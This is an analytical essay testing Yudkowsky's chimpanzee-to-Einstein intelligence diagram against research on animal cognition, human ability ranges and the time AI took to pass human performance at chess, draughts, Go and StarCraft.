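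In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that psychologists who studied animals still thought in terms of the chain. One psychologist they criticized was M. E. Bitterman, who had taught animals to choose between two options, only one of which gave them food, and then repeatedly switched which one did. Rats learned each switch faster than the last, whereas goldfish didn't seem to improve. Turtles behaved like rats when the options differed in position, but like goldfish when they differed in appearance. Bitterman wrote that new ways of learning appear "as we ascend the phyletic scale". Hodos and Campbell replied that there is no such scale. Rats did not evolve from goldfish, or monkeys from rats, so lining them up can't show the stages by which intelligence evolved.

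In an online psychology textbook, Dewey (2007) describes the mistake of ranking animals on a ladder of intelligence. If animals formed a ladder, a rat that got a little cleverer would think like a cat, and "a smart monkey might think like a dull human". Readers can easily take the diagram to mean that improving a chimpanzee would eventually produce a village idiot. In his TED talk, Bostrom describes AI passing through the same levels in turn.

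Macphail accepted that one species could reasonably be called more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems, even if the two had evolved their abilities along different paths. But he didn't think anyone had found such a pair among non-human vertebrates.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1982 Macphail reviewed the experiments on learning in vertebrates and concluded that none had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any two non-human species. He proposed keeping equality as the null hypothesis until evidence overturned it. He made an exception for humans, whose advantage he attributed to an inborn capacity for acquiring language. If he was right, the mouse and the chimpanzee belong at the same point on Yudkowsky's line, with all humans to their right.

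His main argument was that contextual variables can make an animal fail a test. It may not be hungry enough, may not see the display well or may have wings instead of hands. In one experiment, rats ran down an alley for 256 food pellets. When the reward dropped to 16, they became slower than rats that had only ever received 16. They seemed disappointed, which would mean that they had expected the larger reward. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 kept swimming just as fast, and Bitterman inferred that fish can't form expectations. But even rats don't always seem disappointed. When the reward was sugar water that then became weaker, they did not become slower than rats that had only ever received the weaker kind. Bitterman later found, by another method, that goldfish do form the kind of association he had thought they lacked.

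Macphail's critics thought he had made his hypothesis too hard to refute. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, objected that Macphail would accept a difference only after experimenters had consistently reported that some species failed, but such failures are hard to publish because contextual variables might explain them. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, agree with Macphail that non-human vertebrates don't differ in kind, but argue that they differ in degree. They think species differ mainly in how much an experimenter has to allow for contextual variables before the animals succeed. Another review, *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), cites research on birds as evidence that intelligence varies and that some animals do more than learn associations.

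A contextual variable can explain almost any single failure, but it is a less convincing explanation when the same species do worse than others on many unrelated tests.

### A ranking of primates

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, looked for that pattern in published experiments on non-human primates. They collected 30 procedures of nine kinds, covering 24 genera, or groups of closely related species. In one kind of test, the animal had to work a piece of food around the bends in a wire. In another, it watched someone hide a reward and had to remember the place. Deaner and colleagues ranked the genera in each procedure and fitted a model in which

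performance = general ability + aptitude for that kind of problem + error

Removing the second term left the number of correct predictions unchanged, though it would matter a great deal if primates were mainly specialists. General ability alone correctly predicted which of two genera did better in 194 of 229 comparisons (85%), while guessing would be right about half the time. The great apes ranked above every other group.

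The 85% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers estimated each genus's ability from the same comparisons they then predicted. Most genera had also taken part in only a few procedures, and none of the tests was social. Deaner and colleagues call it a mistake to rank species on a one-dimensional scale of intelligence. They argue only that some primates have an ability that helps them in many situations. Their model gives each genus a number, but the distances between the numbers depend on the assumption that general ability follows a bell curve. The study is good evidence for a rough order among primates but gives little evidence of how far apart they are.

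In 2007 Deaner and three colleagues compared these estimates with several measures of brain size and found that overall brain size predicted general ability better than the encephalization quotient did. In a Grand Valley State University article, Deaner cautioned that some correction for body size is probably still necessary, since elephants and whales have larger brains than people and few would call them smarter. The link between brain size and general ability may also not be specific to thinking. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, found that primate brain size predicts sensory and motor abilities about as well as it predicts cognition.

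A separate question is whether a general factor like human g exists within an animal species. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). If every pair of tests correlated at 0.185, a single factor would account for 18.5% of the variance in scores, compared with about half in a typical set of human tests. Particular species may differ from the average. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report a general factor in pigeons and cite similar results for mice. But for many of the animals studied so far, one number would poorly summarize how individuals differ, let alone how species differ.

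### Self-control and small brains

In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues ran new experiments, giving the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go to the open end again instead of reaching straight for the visible food and hitting the side. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food under one cup, then watches the experimenter move the food to another. It fails if it returns to the first cup. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of a species' performance.

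Few of the 36 species were birds. Kabadayi and colleagues then gave three species of the crow family the cylinder task (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). Ravens succeeded every time and jackdaws 97% of the time, which put them level with the great apes. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a jackdaw's about 5, while a chimpanzee's weighs nearly 400. Among the birds, larger brains still went with better scores, but a line fitted to mammals would have predicted far lower scores for the crow family than they achieved. When two species both succeed nearly every time, though, the task can't show which would do better on a harder one.

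Parrots solve many difficult problems, but the four species tested in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) did much worse on the cylinder task than the crows had, though they improved markedly with practice. Either parrots are bad at restraining their movements or the task doesn't measure restraint well. Macphail would have suspected the latter.

The A-not-B results have a similar weakness. A reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025), found that monkeys and apes were the only group to do better than chance, and that among the other mammals brain size was not significantly related to performance. The data included only three bird species, too few to conclude much about birds. Holding back a movement is also a modest form of self-control. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015) argues that MacLean and colleagues' results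 don't explain how self-control evolved, because an animal that can reach around a tube may still be unable to give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

### Counting neurons

One explanation for the crows is that their neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and others used it on 28 bird species and found about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium, the part of the forebrain that performs many of the functions of a mammal's cortex. A capuchin monkey has about as many neurons in its cortex, but its brain is nearly four times as heavy as the raven's.

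Neuron counts therefore bring the birds closer to the primates, but a chimpanzee's cortex has about 7 billion neurons, and the raven matched the chimpanzee on the cylinder task with around a sixth as many. Ranking animals by total neurons would also put African elephants above people. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum, and its cortex has only about a third as many as ours. Counting only cortical neurons would put people above elephants but still below the long-finned pilot whale, which has almost twice as many neurons in its neocortex as a person, according to a 2014 count by Heidi Mortensen and colleagues.

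Neuron counts at least put the species labeled on the diagram in the expected order. A mouse's cortex has about 14 million neurons, a chimpanzee's 7 billion and a human's 16 billion. But the spacing depends on whether we compare the counts by ratio or by difference, as it did for the encephalization quotient. By ratio, the step from mouse to chimpanzee is about nine doublings and the step from chimpanzee to human only slightly more than one, which puts the chimpanzee very close to us. By difference, the steps are 7 billion and 9 billion neurons, which puts the chimpanzee near the middle of the line.

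### Memory and evidence in chimpanzees

A chimpanzee named Ayumu seemed for a while to be an exception to the order. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University showed him five numerals scattered across a touchscreen. After a fraction of a second, white squares covered the numerals, and he had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short a time to move the eyes around the screen, Ayumu was right about 80% of the time and university students about 40%.

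But Ayumu had practised extensively and the students hadn't. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found that people who practised could match him, and the next year Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students had clearly beaten him after enough training. Ayumu's score is still remarkable, but it isn't evidence of a kind of memory that people lack. Even if his advantage had lasted, it would, like Kelly's squirrel, have shown only that people don't dominate every animal.

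Chimpanzees can also do things that many people had thought required human reasoning. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues describe experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda. A chimpanzee got a clue about which of two containers held food and chose one. It then got a clue pointing to the other container and could switch. Seeing the food was strong evidence, while hearing something rattle inside was weak. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new clue was stronger than the old one and to stay with their first choice when it was weaker. They also took account of evidence about the evidence, for example by relying less on a rattle after learning that a stone could have made it.

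The chimpanzees' ability to weigh evidence narrows the gap between them and the village idiot in one respect that seemed especially human, but a large difference remains in what the evidence can be about. The chimpanzees weighed sights and sounds from a container in front of them, whereas almost any adult can weigh two neighbours' conflicting accounts of something that happened last year.

### Apes and two-year-olds

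In the most direct comparison of apes with people, published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as cups changed places, judging which plate had more food, or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social. In one, a person showed how to get a reward out of a tube, and in another the child or ape had to work out which cup a person was trying to open.

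On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each got about two-thirds right, slightly ahead of the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes only about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from others and communicating with them, and that these develop before children pull ahead of apes in other kinds of thinking. If general intelligence alone separated the species, the children should have led by a similar margin on both sets of tasks.

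Later studies suggest some caution about what these tasks can detect. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, and found that chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial understanding and tool use. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, tested three species of lemur, including the gray mouse lemur, whose brain is 1.6 cubic centimetres, compared with 368 for a chimpanzee's. The lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but equally well on the social ones. However, that comparison left out two of the tasks most likely to separate the species: tool use, which only one lemur managed, and learning from a demonstration, which none did.

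The children also had an advantage in the social tasks because a human gave the clues. A chimpanzee might do better at reading another chimpanzee. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the tasks were originally designed to bring out specifically human skills, so the results may underestimate what other primates can do. But the design of the tasks doesn't fully explain the difference, because children are also much better at building on what their companions have discovered.

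In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Each later stage required the solution to the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours with the box, only 1 of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught and copied one another and sometimes shared the rewards, while the chimpanzees mostly worked for themselves.

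### How much of the gap is culture

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance less to individual intelligence than to culture. Each generation learns a huge stock of skills from the one before, adds a little and passes it on. No one person could invent most of these skills. As evidence he describes European explorers who were stranded where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha people used for flour. They didn't prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, and they starved to death despite eating plenty of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

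Burke and Wills had human brains and a European education, but they did not know how to make nardoo safe to eat. A chimpanzee in the wild also has only what it can work out for itself or learn from its group. On Henrich's account, comparing a modern adult with a chimpanzee therefore mixes the difference between the individuals with the difference in what their societies have taught them.

The difference between the individuals is still large, because an animal can't benefit from culture that it can't absorb. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace had a chimpanzee named Nim raised partly in a New York family and taught sign language. Nim learned about 125 signs over years of teaching, but Terrace concluded that he never combined them into sentences, which nearly every child learns to do without lessons. Macphail's explanation, a language device, is therefore partly compatible with Henrich's,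 which is culture, because language is the main way people pass on what they know.

Chimpanzees are capable of some social learning. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that none of 66 chimpanzees discovered how to work a nut-dispensing machine in three months, but 14 learned it after the researchers trained one animal in each group to demonstrate. If social learning in chimpanzees and humans differs only in degree, a fairly small improvement could have large consequences once a species learns well enough for its knowledge to build up.

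This makes the wide gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot ambiguous. It is well supported, whatever its exact size, if it compares what a chimpanzee and an ordinary adult can do. Yudkowsky defended it as a comparison of brain designs, which is much less secure because the adult's lead includes thousands of years of other people's discoveries. A person who grew up without any of those discoveries would belong to the same species as Einstein but would be much closer to the chimpanzee in what they could accomplish.

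## How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky put the village idiot beside Einstein because their brains have nearly the same design. Written out in full, his argument has three premises:

1. All human brains have nearly the same design.
2. A chimpanzee's brain differs from a human brain far more than two human brains differ from each other.
3. The more two brains differ in design, the more they differ in intelligence.

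If all three are true, any two people are much closer to each other in intelligence than either is to a chimpanzee.

### Similar brains, different abilities

There is good evidence that people share a design. Apart from injuries and rare disorders, everyone's brain has the same parts in the same places, and the DNA of two unrelated people differs at only about one letter in a thousand. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about twelve letters in a thousand where the two sequences line up, so chimpanzees are genetically further from us than we are from each other. But much of the difference between human and chimpanzee brains is size. The neuroscientist Herculano-Houzel has described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a little over twice as many neurons in its cortex. If human thought came mostly from enlarging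 an ape's brain, a modest change in design had an enormous effect.

That is a problem for the weakest of the three premises, that intelligence differs in proportion to design. People with phenylketonuria inherit two faulty copies of a single gene, so they can't break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. It builds up and damages the developing brain. Before newborn testing began in the 1960s, most people with the condition grew up with a severe intellectual disability. Those who start a special diet soon after birth now usually have intelligence in the normal range. So a difference in one gene, or only in diet, can make two people differ more in intelligence than most pairs of adults do. Animals with very different brain designs can also perform alike. Ravens matched the great apes at reaching around a transparent tube, although the forebrains of birds and mammals have quite different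 layouts.

A looser version of the premise is consistent with these cases. Nearly all people learn to talk, recognise hundreds of faces and guess what others want, surely in part because their brains share a design. But we can't infer from this how much people differ at everything else, which is easier to find out by measuring their performance.

### How far the best outperform the rest

AI Impacts argues that the human range is wide, at least on tasks people care about. Someone in a coma fails at almost any mental task, and AI Impacts supposes that people are spread from there to the world champion, including some who can recognise a cat only slightly better than chance. This is true but is only weak evidence against the diagram. Yudkowsky used "village idiot" to mean someone at the low end of ordinary life, whereas a range that starts at coma also includes the mouse and the chimpanzee.

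The more important part of the case compares mediocre performers with the best. If a mediocre worker produces 1 unit and the best produces 10, the gap between them is nine times the gap between the mediocre worker and someone who produces nothing. AI Impacts gives examples of such ratios from mathematics, programming and scientific research, but is unsure how common they are and how much they reflect general ability rather than training.

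Its mathematical example is the Putnam competition, an annual exam for North American undergraduates. One year, a third of the entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100. The exam has twelve very hard problems worth ten points each, and the median score is often 0 or 1, even though most entrants are studying mathematics. The ratio of 100 to 0 is infinite, but it reflects the difficulty of the problems as much as the entrants' abilities, since the same students would all score close to full marks on a long division exam.

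We can quantify this effect with the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose one student's ability is 3 units above another's and the slope is 1. On an exam whose difficulty equals the better student's ability, the equation gives expected scores of 50% and 5%, so the better student scores ten times as high. If the exam is 6 units easier and the students' abilities stay the same, the expected scores are 99.8% and 95%, a ratio of 1.05.

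The most famous figure for programmers is 28 to 1. In 1966 Grant and Sackman had twelve professionals debug programs, and reported that the slowest took 170 hours and the fastest 6. *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) points out that this comparison mixes people who worked at a terminal with people who had to wait two hours for each result. Within either group the largest ratio was 14. Three of the twelve had written their programs in assembly language, which is much more laborious, and without them the ratio falls to 9.5.

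Even a correct ratio of slowest to fastest is a poor measure, because it keeps rising as more people take part and someone slower turns up. Prechelt collected working times from 61 experiments or parts of experiments and compared the typical member of the slower half with the typical member of the faster half. The ratio was usually about 2, and comparing the slowest and fastest quarters raised it only to between 2 and 3. In one experiment described in Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022), the slowest Java programmer took 17 times as long as the fastest, but the programmer at the 75th percentile for time took only 2.55 times as long as the one at the 25th.

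Not everyone accepts the smaller figures. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls a tenfold difference between equally experienced programmers one of the most replicated results in software engineering. Part of the disagreement may come from the settings researchers study. In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen analysed four data sets in which developers solved the same tasks to an acceptable standard, and found that the top half were 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half. But he also describes a company where the most productive quarter of almost 200 programmers completed 77% of the tasks over 12 years. That is ten times as many tasks per person as the other three-quarters completed, although some of the programmers didn't work on the system full time.

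Some of the spread is variation within individuals. In Jørgensen's data, about 30% of the variance in productivity came from the same developer doing better on one task than on another. Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball* summarises a study from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that attributes much of the variation to people's good and bad days and to a few very poor performers. But all these experiments leave out people who can't program, so they understate the range among people in general.

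### Whether output measures ability

In 1957 William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor who later promoted eugenics, counted the papers and patents of scientists in several laboratories and found that a small number produced far more than the rest. AI Impacts reports that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous.

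Shockley himself had an explanation that doesn't require the top scientists to be ten times as able. As *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on an ecology blog, explains, he supposed that a scientist has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper:

- think of a good problem
- work on it effectively
- recognise a worthwhile result
- decide when to stop and write it up
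- write adequately
- profit from criticism
- find the determination to submit the paper
- persist with any changes the journal wants

The rate at which a scientist publishes is the product of the chances of clearing each hurdle. Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight will publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as many papers as the average scientist. Someone only a third better at each will publish ten times as many. Several of the hurdles depend more on persistence than on intelligence.

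Readers of the post offered another explanation, the Matthew effect, in which early success attracts money, assistants and collaborators, and these bring more success. Two equally able scientists could end up with very different numbers of papers because one was lucky at the start. Output is a reasonable measure of what people contribute, but a tenfold difference in papers could come from a much smaller difference in ability, or from none.

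### Wechsler's ratios

David Wechsler, the American psychologist whose intelligence tests later became the most widely used in the world, tried to measure the human range in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). He used about ninety sets of measurements, from pulse rates to memory tests. In each, he took roughly the second-highest and second-lowest people in a thousand and divided the higher score by the lower. William Stephenson's 1936 review of the book lists some of the results.

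| Measure | Ratio of high to low |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they usually believe. Ratios tended to be higher for more complex abilities, but few in the review are much above 3.

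Some of these ratios mean little because their scales have no true zero. If Wechsler had measured body temperature from absolute zero, its ratio would have been below 1.01. IQ also lacks a true zero. A modern test has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the second-highest of a thousand people scores about 143 and the second-lowest about 57, a ratio of 2.5. If psychologists had set the average at 500 and kept the same standard deviation, the ratio for the same two people would be 1.2. The figures for card sorting and the high jump are better evidence, since seconds and centimetres have a true zero.

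Stephenson, himself a psychologist, accepted the ratios for physical traits but thought Wechsler would have found larger ones for mental abilities if he had looked further. On an intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 students a year, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. Stephenson expected a wider sample to push the ratio into the hundreds. As with the Putnam, the design of the test affects how far apart the scores are. Each question had a time limit, so slow students could rarely finish one and got hardly any right.

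Wechsler's ratios also describe what people could do when they were tested, with whatever training they had already had. In Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, Turkheimer notes that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean present ability. Present ability can be far below what a person could reach with practice. In a study that Anders Ericsson and colleagues published in 1980, a student who could at first repeat about 7 digits after hearing them once practised for some 230 hours and reached almost 80. He was a runner, and he had learned to group the digits into running times. His span for letters stayed at about 6. Practice had raised one narrow skill elevenfold without changing the design of his brain.

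Wechsler had his own explanation for why people's achievements nonetheless differ so much. He thought a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to vast differences in output. Shockley's model shows how that could happen. Suppose that each of the eight abilities varies by a ratio of 2 between Wechsler's two people in a thousand, and that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Multiplying the abilities means adding their logarithms. If the eight are unrelated, the spread of the total grows with the square root of eight, so the ratio for output is

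2^√8 ≈ 7

Starting from a ratio of 2.5 gives about 13. If whoever was best at one ability was best at all of them, a ratio of 2 in each would give a combined ratio of 2⁸, or 256. Real abilities correlate to some degree, so ranges as narrow as Wechsler's are compatible with some scientists publishing ten or more times as much as their colleagues.

Yudkowsky wanted his line to show whatever in a mind produces achievements, which is closer to the separate abilities than to the number of papers. Wechsler's ratios for those abilities aren't enough to support him, because the diagram compares the gap between two people with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee, and Wechsler measured no chimpanzees. Suppose the slowest of a thousand people sorts 20 cards in a minute and the fastest sorts 50, a difference of 30 cards. A chimpanzee can't sort fewer than 0, so it is at most 20 cards below the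 slowest person. Whenever the best person scores more than twice as high as the worst on a scale with a true zero, the human range is larger than all the space below it. Comparing ratios removes this limit, because the slowest person would sort 20 times as many cards as a chimpanzee that sorted one. The human range Wechsler found is therefore narrow only if scores are compared by ratio.

### Mutations and broken machines

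Even if people's brains are very alike, they perform differently. AI Impacts attributes this to the harmful mutations that every population carries.

Every child is born with several dozen mutations that neither parent had. Most do nothing, but a few do harm. Suppose each child gets one new harmful mutation on average, and each such mutation reduces the number of children its carrier has by 1%. Selection then removes about 1% of the existing harmful mutations in every generation. If people carry 50 each, selection removes half a mutation per person while one new one arrives, so the number rises. At 100 each, it removes one and one arrives, and the number stays there. In general,

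mutations per person = new harmful mutations per child ÷ reduction in offspring from each mutation

The number of these mutations varies by chance from person to person. If the average is 100, the standard deviation is about 10, so among a thousand people the lowest count would be about 70 and the highest about 130. If each mutation lowers performance on some mental task by 1.5%, the person with 60 fewer does about two and a half times as well. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that people who share a single brain design could differ as much as Wechsler's subjects did simply because they carry different numbers of mutations.

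Genetic studies give the idea some support. In 2018 David Hill and colleagues analysed the DNA and intelligence test scores of about 20,000 people in Scotland, many of them relatives. More than half of the genetic influence they detected came from variants that surveys of common DNA differences miss. We would expect this if selection keeps harmful variants rare, although common variants, schooling and health also contribute to differences between people.

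The calculation uses the rate of mutation, the strength of selection and the harm each mutation does. It leaves out how hard it is to design a better brain, which is what matters for the diagram. People would differ by the same amount whether improving on the best of them was easy or almost impossible. AI Impacts' comparison with a broken machine illustrates this. If someone knocked a few random teeth off the gears of a thousand identical watches, some would still keep good time, some would run slow and some would stop. They would perform very differently despite having almost the same design, but a watchmaker who wanted to build a more accurate watch would learn almost nothing from those differences.

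The mutation argument therefore removes a reason for thinking the human range is narrow, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. AI Impacts suggests that other findings would tell us more about how hard intelligence is to improve. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new features in the brain's architecture, such features would presumably not be very hard to find. If people became much smarter whenever their brains spent more energy on thinking, making a mind bigger might be enough to make it much better.

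### Alexander's explanations

On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander tried to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument, which he had once found convincing, with AI Impacts' finding that programs took decades to get from mediocre to top human play in games such as chess. He liked the argument that mutations may explain why people differ, but thought it left the main puzzle unsolved, because it still seemed to him that the gap between a mouse and an average person must be immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

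One of Alexander's suggestions is that evolution built the brain for particular jobs, and that chess isn't one of them. A person's brain does very complicated calculations to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their head. He compares this to a girl whose $5,000 gaming computer is locked so that it runs only *Minecraft*. To do her homework, she builds a calculator out of *Minecraft* blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second. A poor chess player might be in a similar position, while a master has found a way to use much more of the brain's power, such as its ability to recognise patterns at a glance. This would explain why people are so similar at seeing and walking but so different at chess and arithmetic.

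Alexander gave driving as an objection to his own idea. Driving relies on recognising objects and coordinating movement, which the brain evolved to do, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. However, he was judging drivers by their preventable accidents, which exaggerate small differences in skill. A driver who makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 decisions will crash ten times as often as one who makes it once in a million, although both avoid serious mistakes in more than 99.99% of their decisions.

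Another possibility is that machines don't really spend long at a human level. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person but performs badly when there is ice or an animal on the road, and the combination happens to put its overall performance within the human range. Alexander was surprised that this happens so often. Several readers replied that people notice only the cases where it does. Nobody holds contests between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters, because the results would be obvious.

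This reply also casts some doubt on the evidence for a wide range. Suppose AI takes 40 years to cross the human range at half of all tasks and one year at the other half. If the crossings begin at random times, then at any moment AI will be crossing the range at 40 slow tasks for every quick one. People looking for examples of machines competing with humans will mostly find tasks at which people differ a lot, even though the two kinds of task are equally common.

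Alexander's last suggestion is that the range really is immense, because humans are so far beyond every other animal. This is the idea behind his "Zoological IQ", on which the village idiot is much further from Einstein than from a chimpanzee. He suggests that humans might be to intelligence what whales are to size. Two subspecies of blue whale differ in weight by more than an elephant and a bacterium do. Once whales had a way of life in which great size was useful, they evolved to be so large that the variation among them exceeds the full size of most other species.

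The suggestion fits well with the mutation argument. Harmful mutations can only take away abilities a healthy brain would have, so the more a healthy brain can do, the further people can fall short of it and still be well above a chimpanzee. But the whale analogy depends on comparing weights by difference rather than by ratio. An elephant is more than a billion billion times as heavy as a bacterium, while the larger whale is less than twice as heavy as the smaller. Alexander admitted he had little against the idea except a feeling that it couldn't be true, but he also had little direct evidence for it.

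The explanation from purpose-built brains has more support, because it also fits the comparisons between apes and children. People differ least at things that almost everyone learns without lessons, such as speaking a first language, and no chimpanzee has learned to speak one. People differ most at things like physics, which took a culture to develop and takes years to learn. An adult who never studied physics can do about as much of it as a chimpanzee can. Yudkowsky's drawing would therefore be almost exactly right if the line measured learning to talk. If it measured physics, Hofstadter would be correct to put Einstein far to the right, and the village idiot would be next to the chimpanzee.

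## How long AI has taken to cross the human range

Read as a forecast, the diagram implies that AI will take many decades to reach the village idiot's level, and then only days or months to pass Einstein. AI Impacts checked this against the history of AI on individual tasks, mostly games, and found that machines usually took decades to get from the level of weak players to the level of the best.

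### When to start the clock

In December 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It began with random moves, and after four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a program already far better than any person. The first complete chess program dates from 1957. Machines therefore crossed the human range at chess in under four hours if we count from the first system that used the winning method, or in about half a century if we count from the first program of any kind that could play like a beginner.

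The long clock measures what people usually want to learn from the diagram: how much warning they would get between a machine of ordinary human ability and one better than everybody. The short clock shows how fast progress can be once someone has the right method and enough hardware (AlphaZero played its practice games on about 5,000 specialised chips), but it leaves out the decades spent looking for the method.

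### Chess and the Elo scale

Chess is the best-documented case because players have ratings. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, and a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's has

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Two chess players with equal ratings should each score an average of 0.5 per game. A player rated 400 points higher should average 10/11, or about 0.91, which is ten times the opponent's score. With an 800-point lead, the ratio is 100 to 1. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten wherever the two players are on the scale, so gaps between chess players can be compared, at least as odds of winning.

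A beginner at chess has a rating of about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2882, in 2014. The average player is 700 points above the beginner and almost 1,400 below Carlsen.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level machine to 1957 and the first rated above every human to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902. On those dates, the crossing took 49 years. One could instead end the crossing in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. The start date is less certain than the end date because the 1957 rating comes from a chart with no stated source. *A closer look at chess scalings*, which uses yearly ratings of programs on ordinary home hardware, covers a shorter period.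 Its list begins in 1984 with a machine rated 1631, a little above the average player, and a program passed human level in 2005.

Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. Bostrom was right that nothing special happens at the human level, since progress neither stopped nor slowed there. But it didn't speed up much either, and the human range was wide enough that programs took half a century to cross it.

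### Other games, pictures and eyes

AI Impacts' dates for five tasks mostly show machines taking longer to get from beginner level to the level of the best people than to reach beginner level. If the diagram were a good forecast, reaching beginner level would have taken much longer than the rest.

| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to about the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years |
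| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 20 years |
| Naming objects in pictures | over 14 years | 3 years |

The draughts figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, which warns that its data are somewhat unreliable. Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a draughts program on television in 1956. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, the best player in the game's history, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat Tinsley, so the 38 years from 1956 to 1994 end with a machine about level with the best human player.

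AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go, although people cite the game as the case of a sudden leap. AI Impacts' older estimate was about 25 years. Grace (2020) points out in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs had been better than human beginners since at least 1987. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones, and in September 2015 programs were still no match for professionals. That October DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016 and Ke Jie, who ranked first, in May 2017. AlphaGo therefore took 19 months to go from its first win against a professional to beating the top-ranked player.

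Grace supports the end date with a match between two versions of AlphaGo. The May version's three wins over Ke Jie don't prove that it was the better player. But a new version that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 Elo points. The October version was better than Ke Jie unless he would have beaten the May version almost nine times in ten.

The StarCraft case is weaker. StarCraft is a war game in which players command armies in real time. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) relies on people who write StarCraft programs to date beginner-level play to the game's release in 1998. He ends the period in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so AlphaStar was not clearly better than the best human. AlphaStar also played StarCraft II, while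 the 1998 date is for the original StarCraft.

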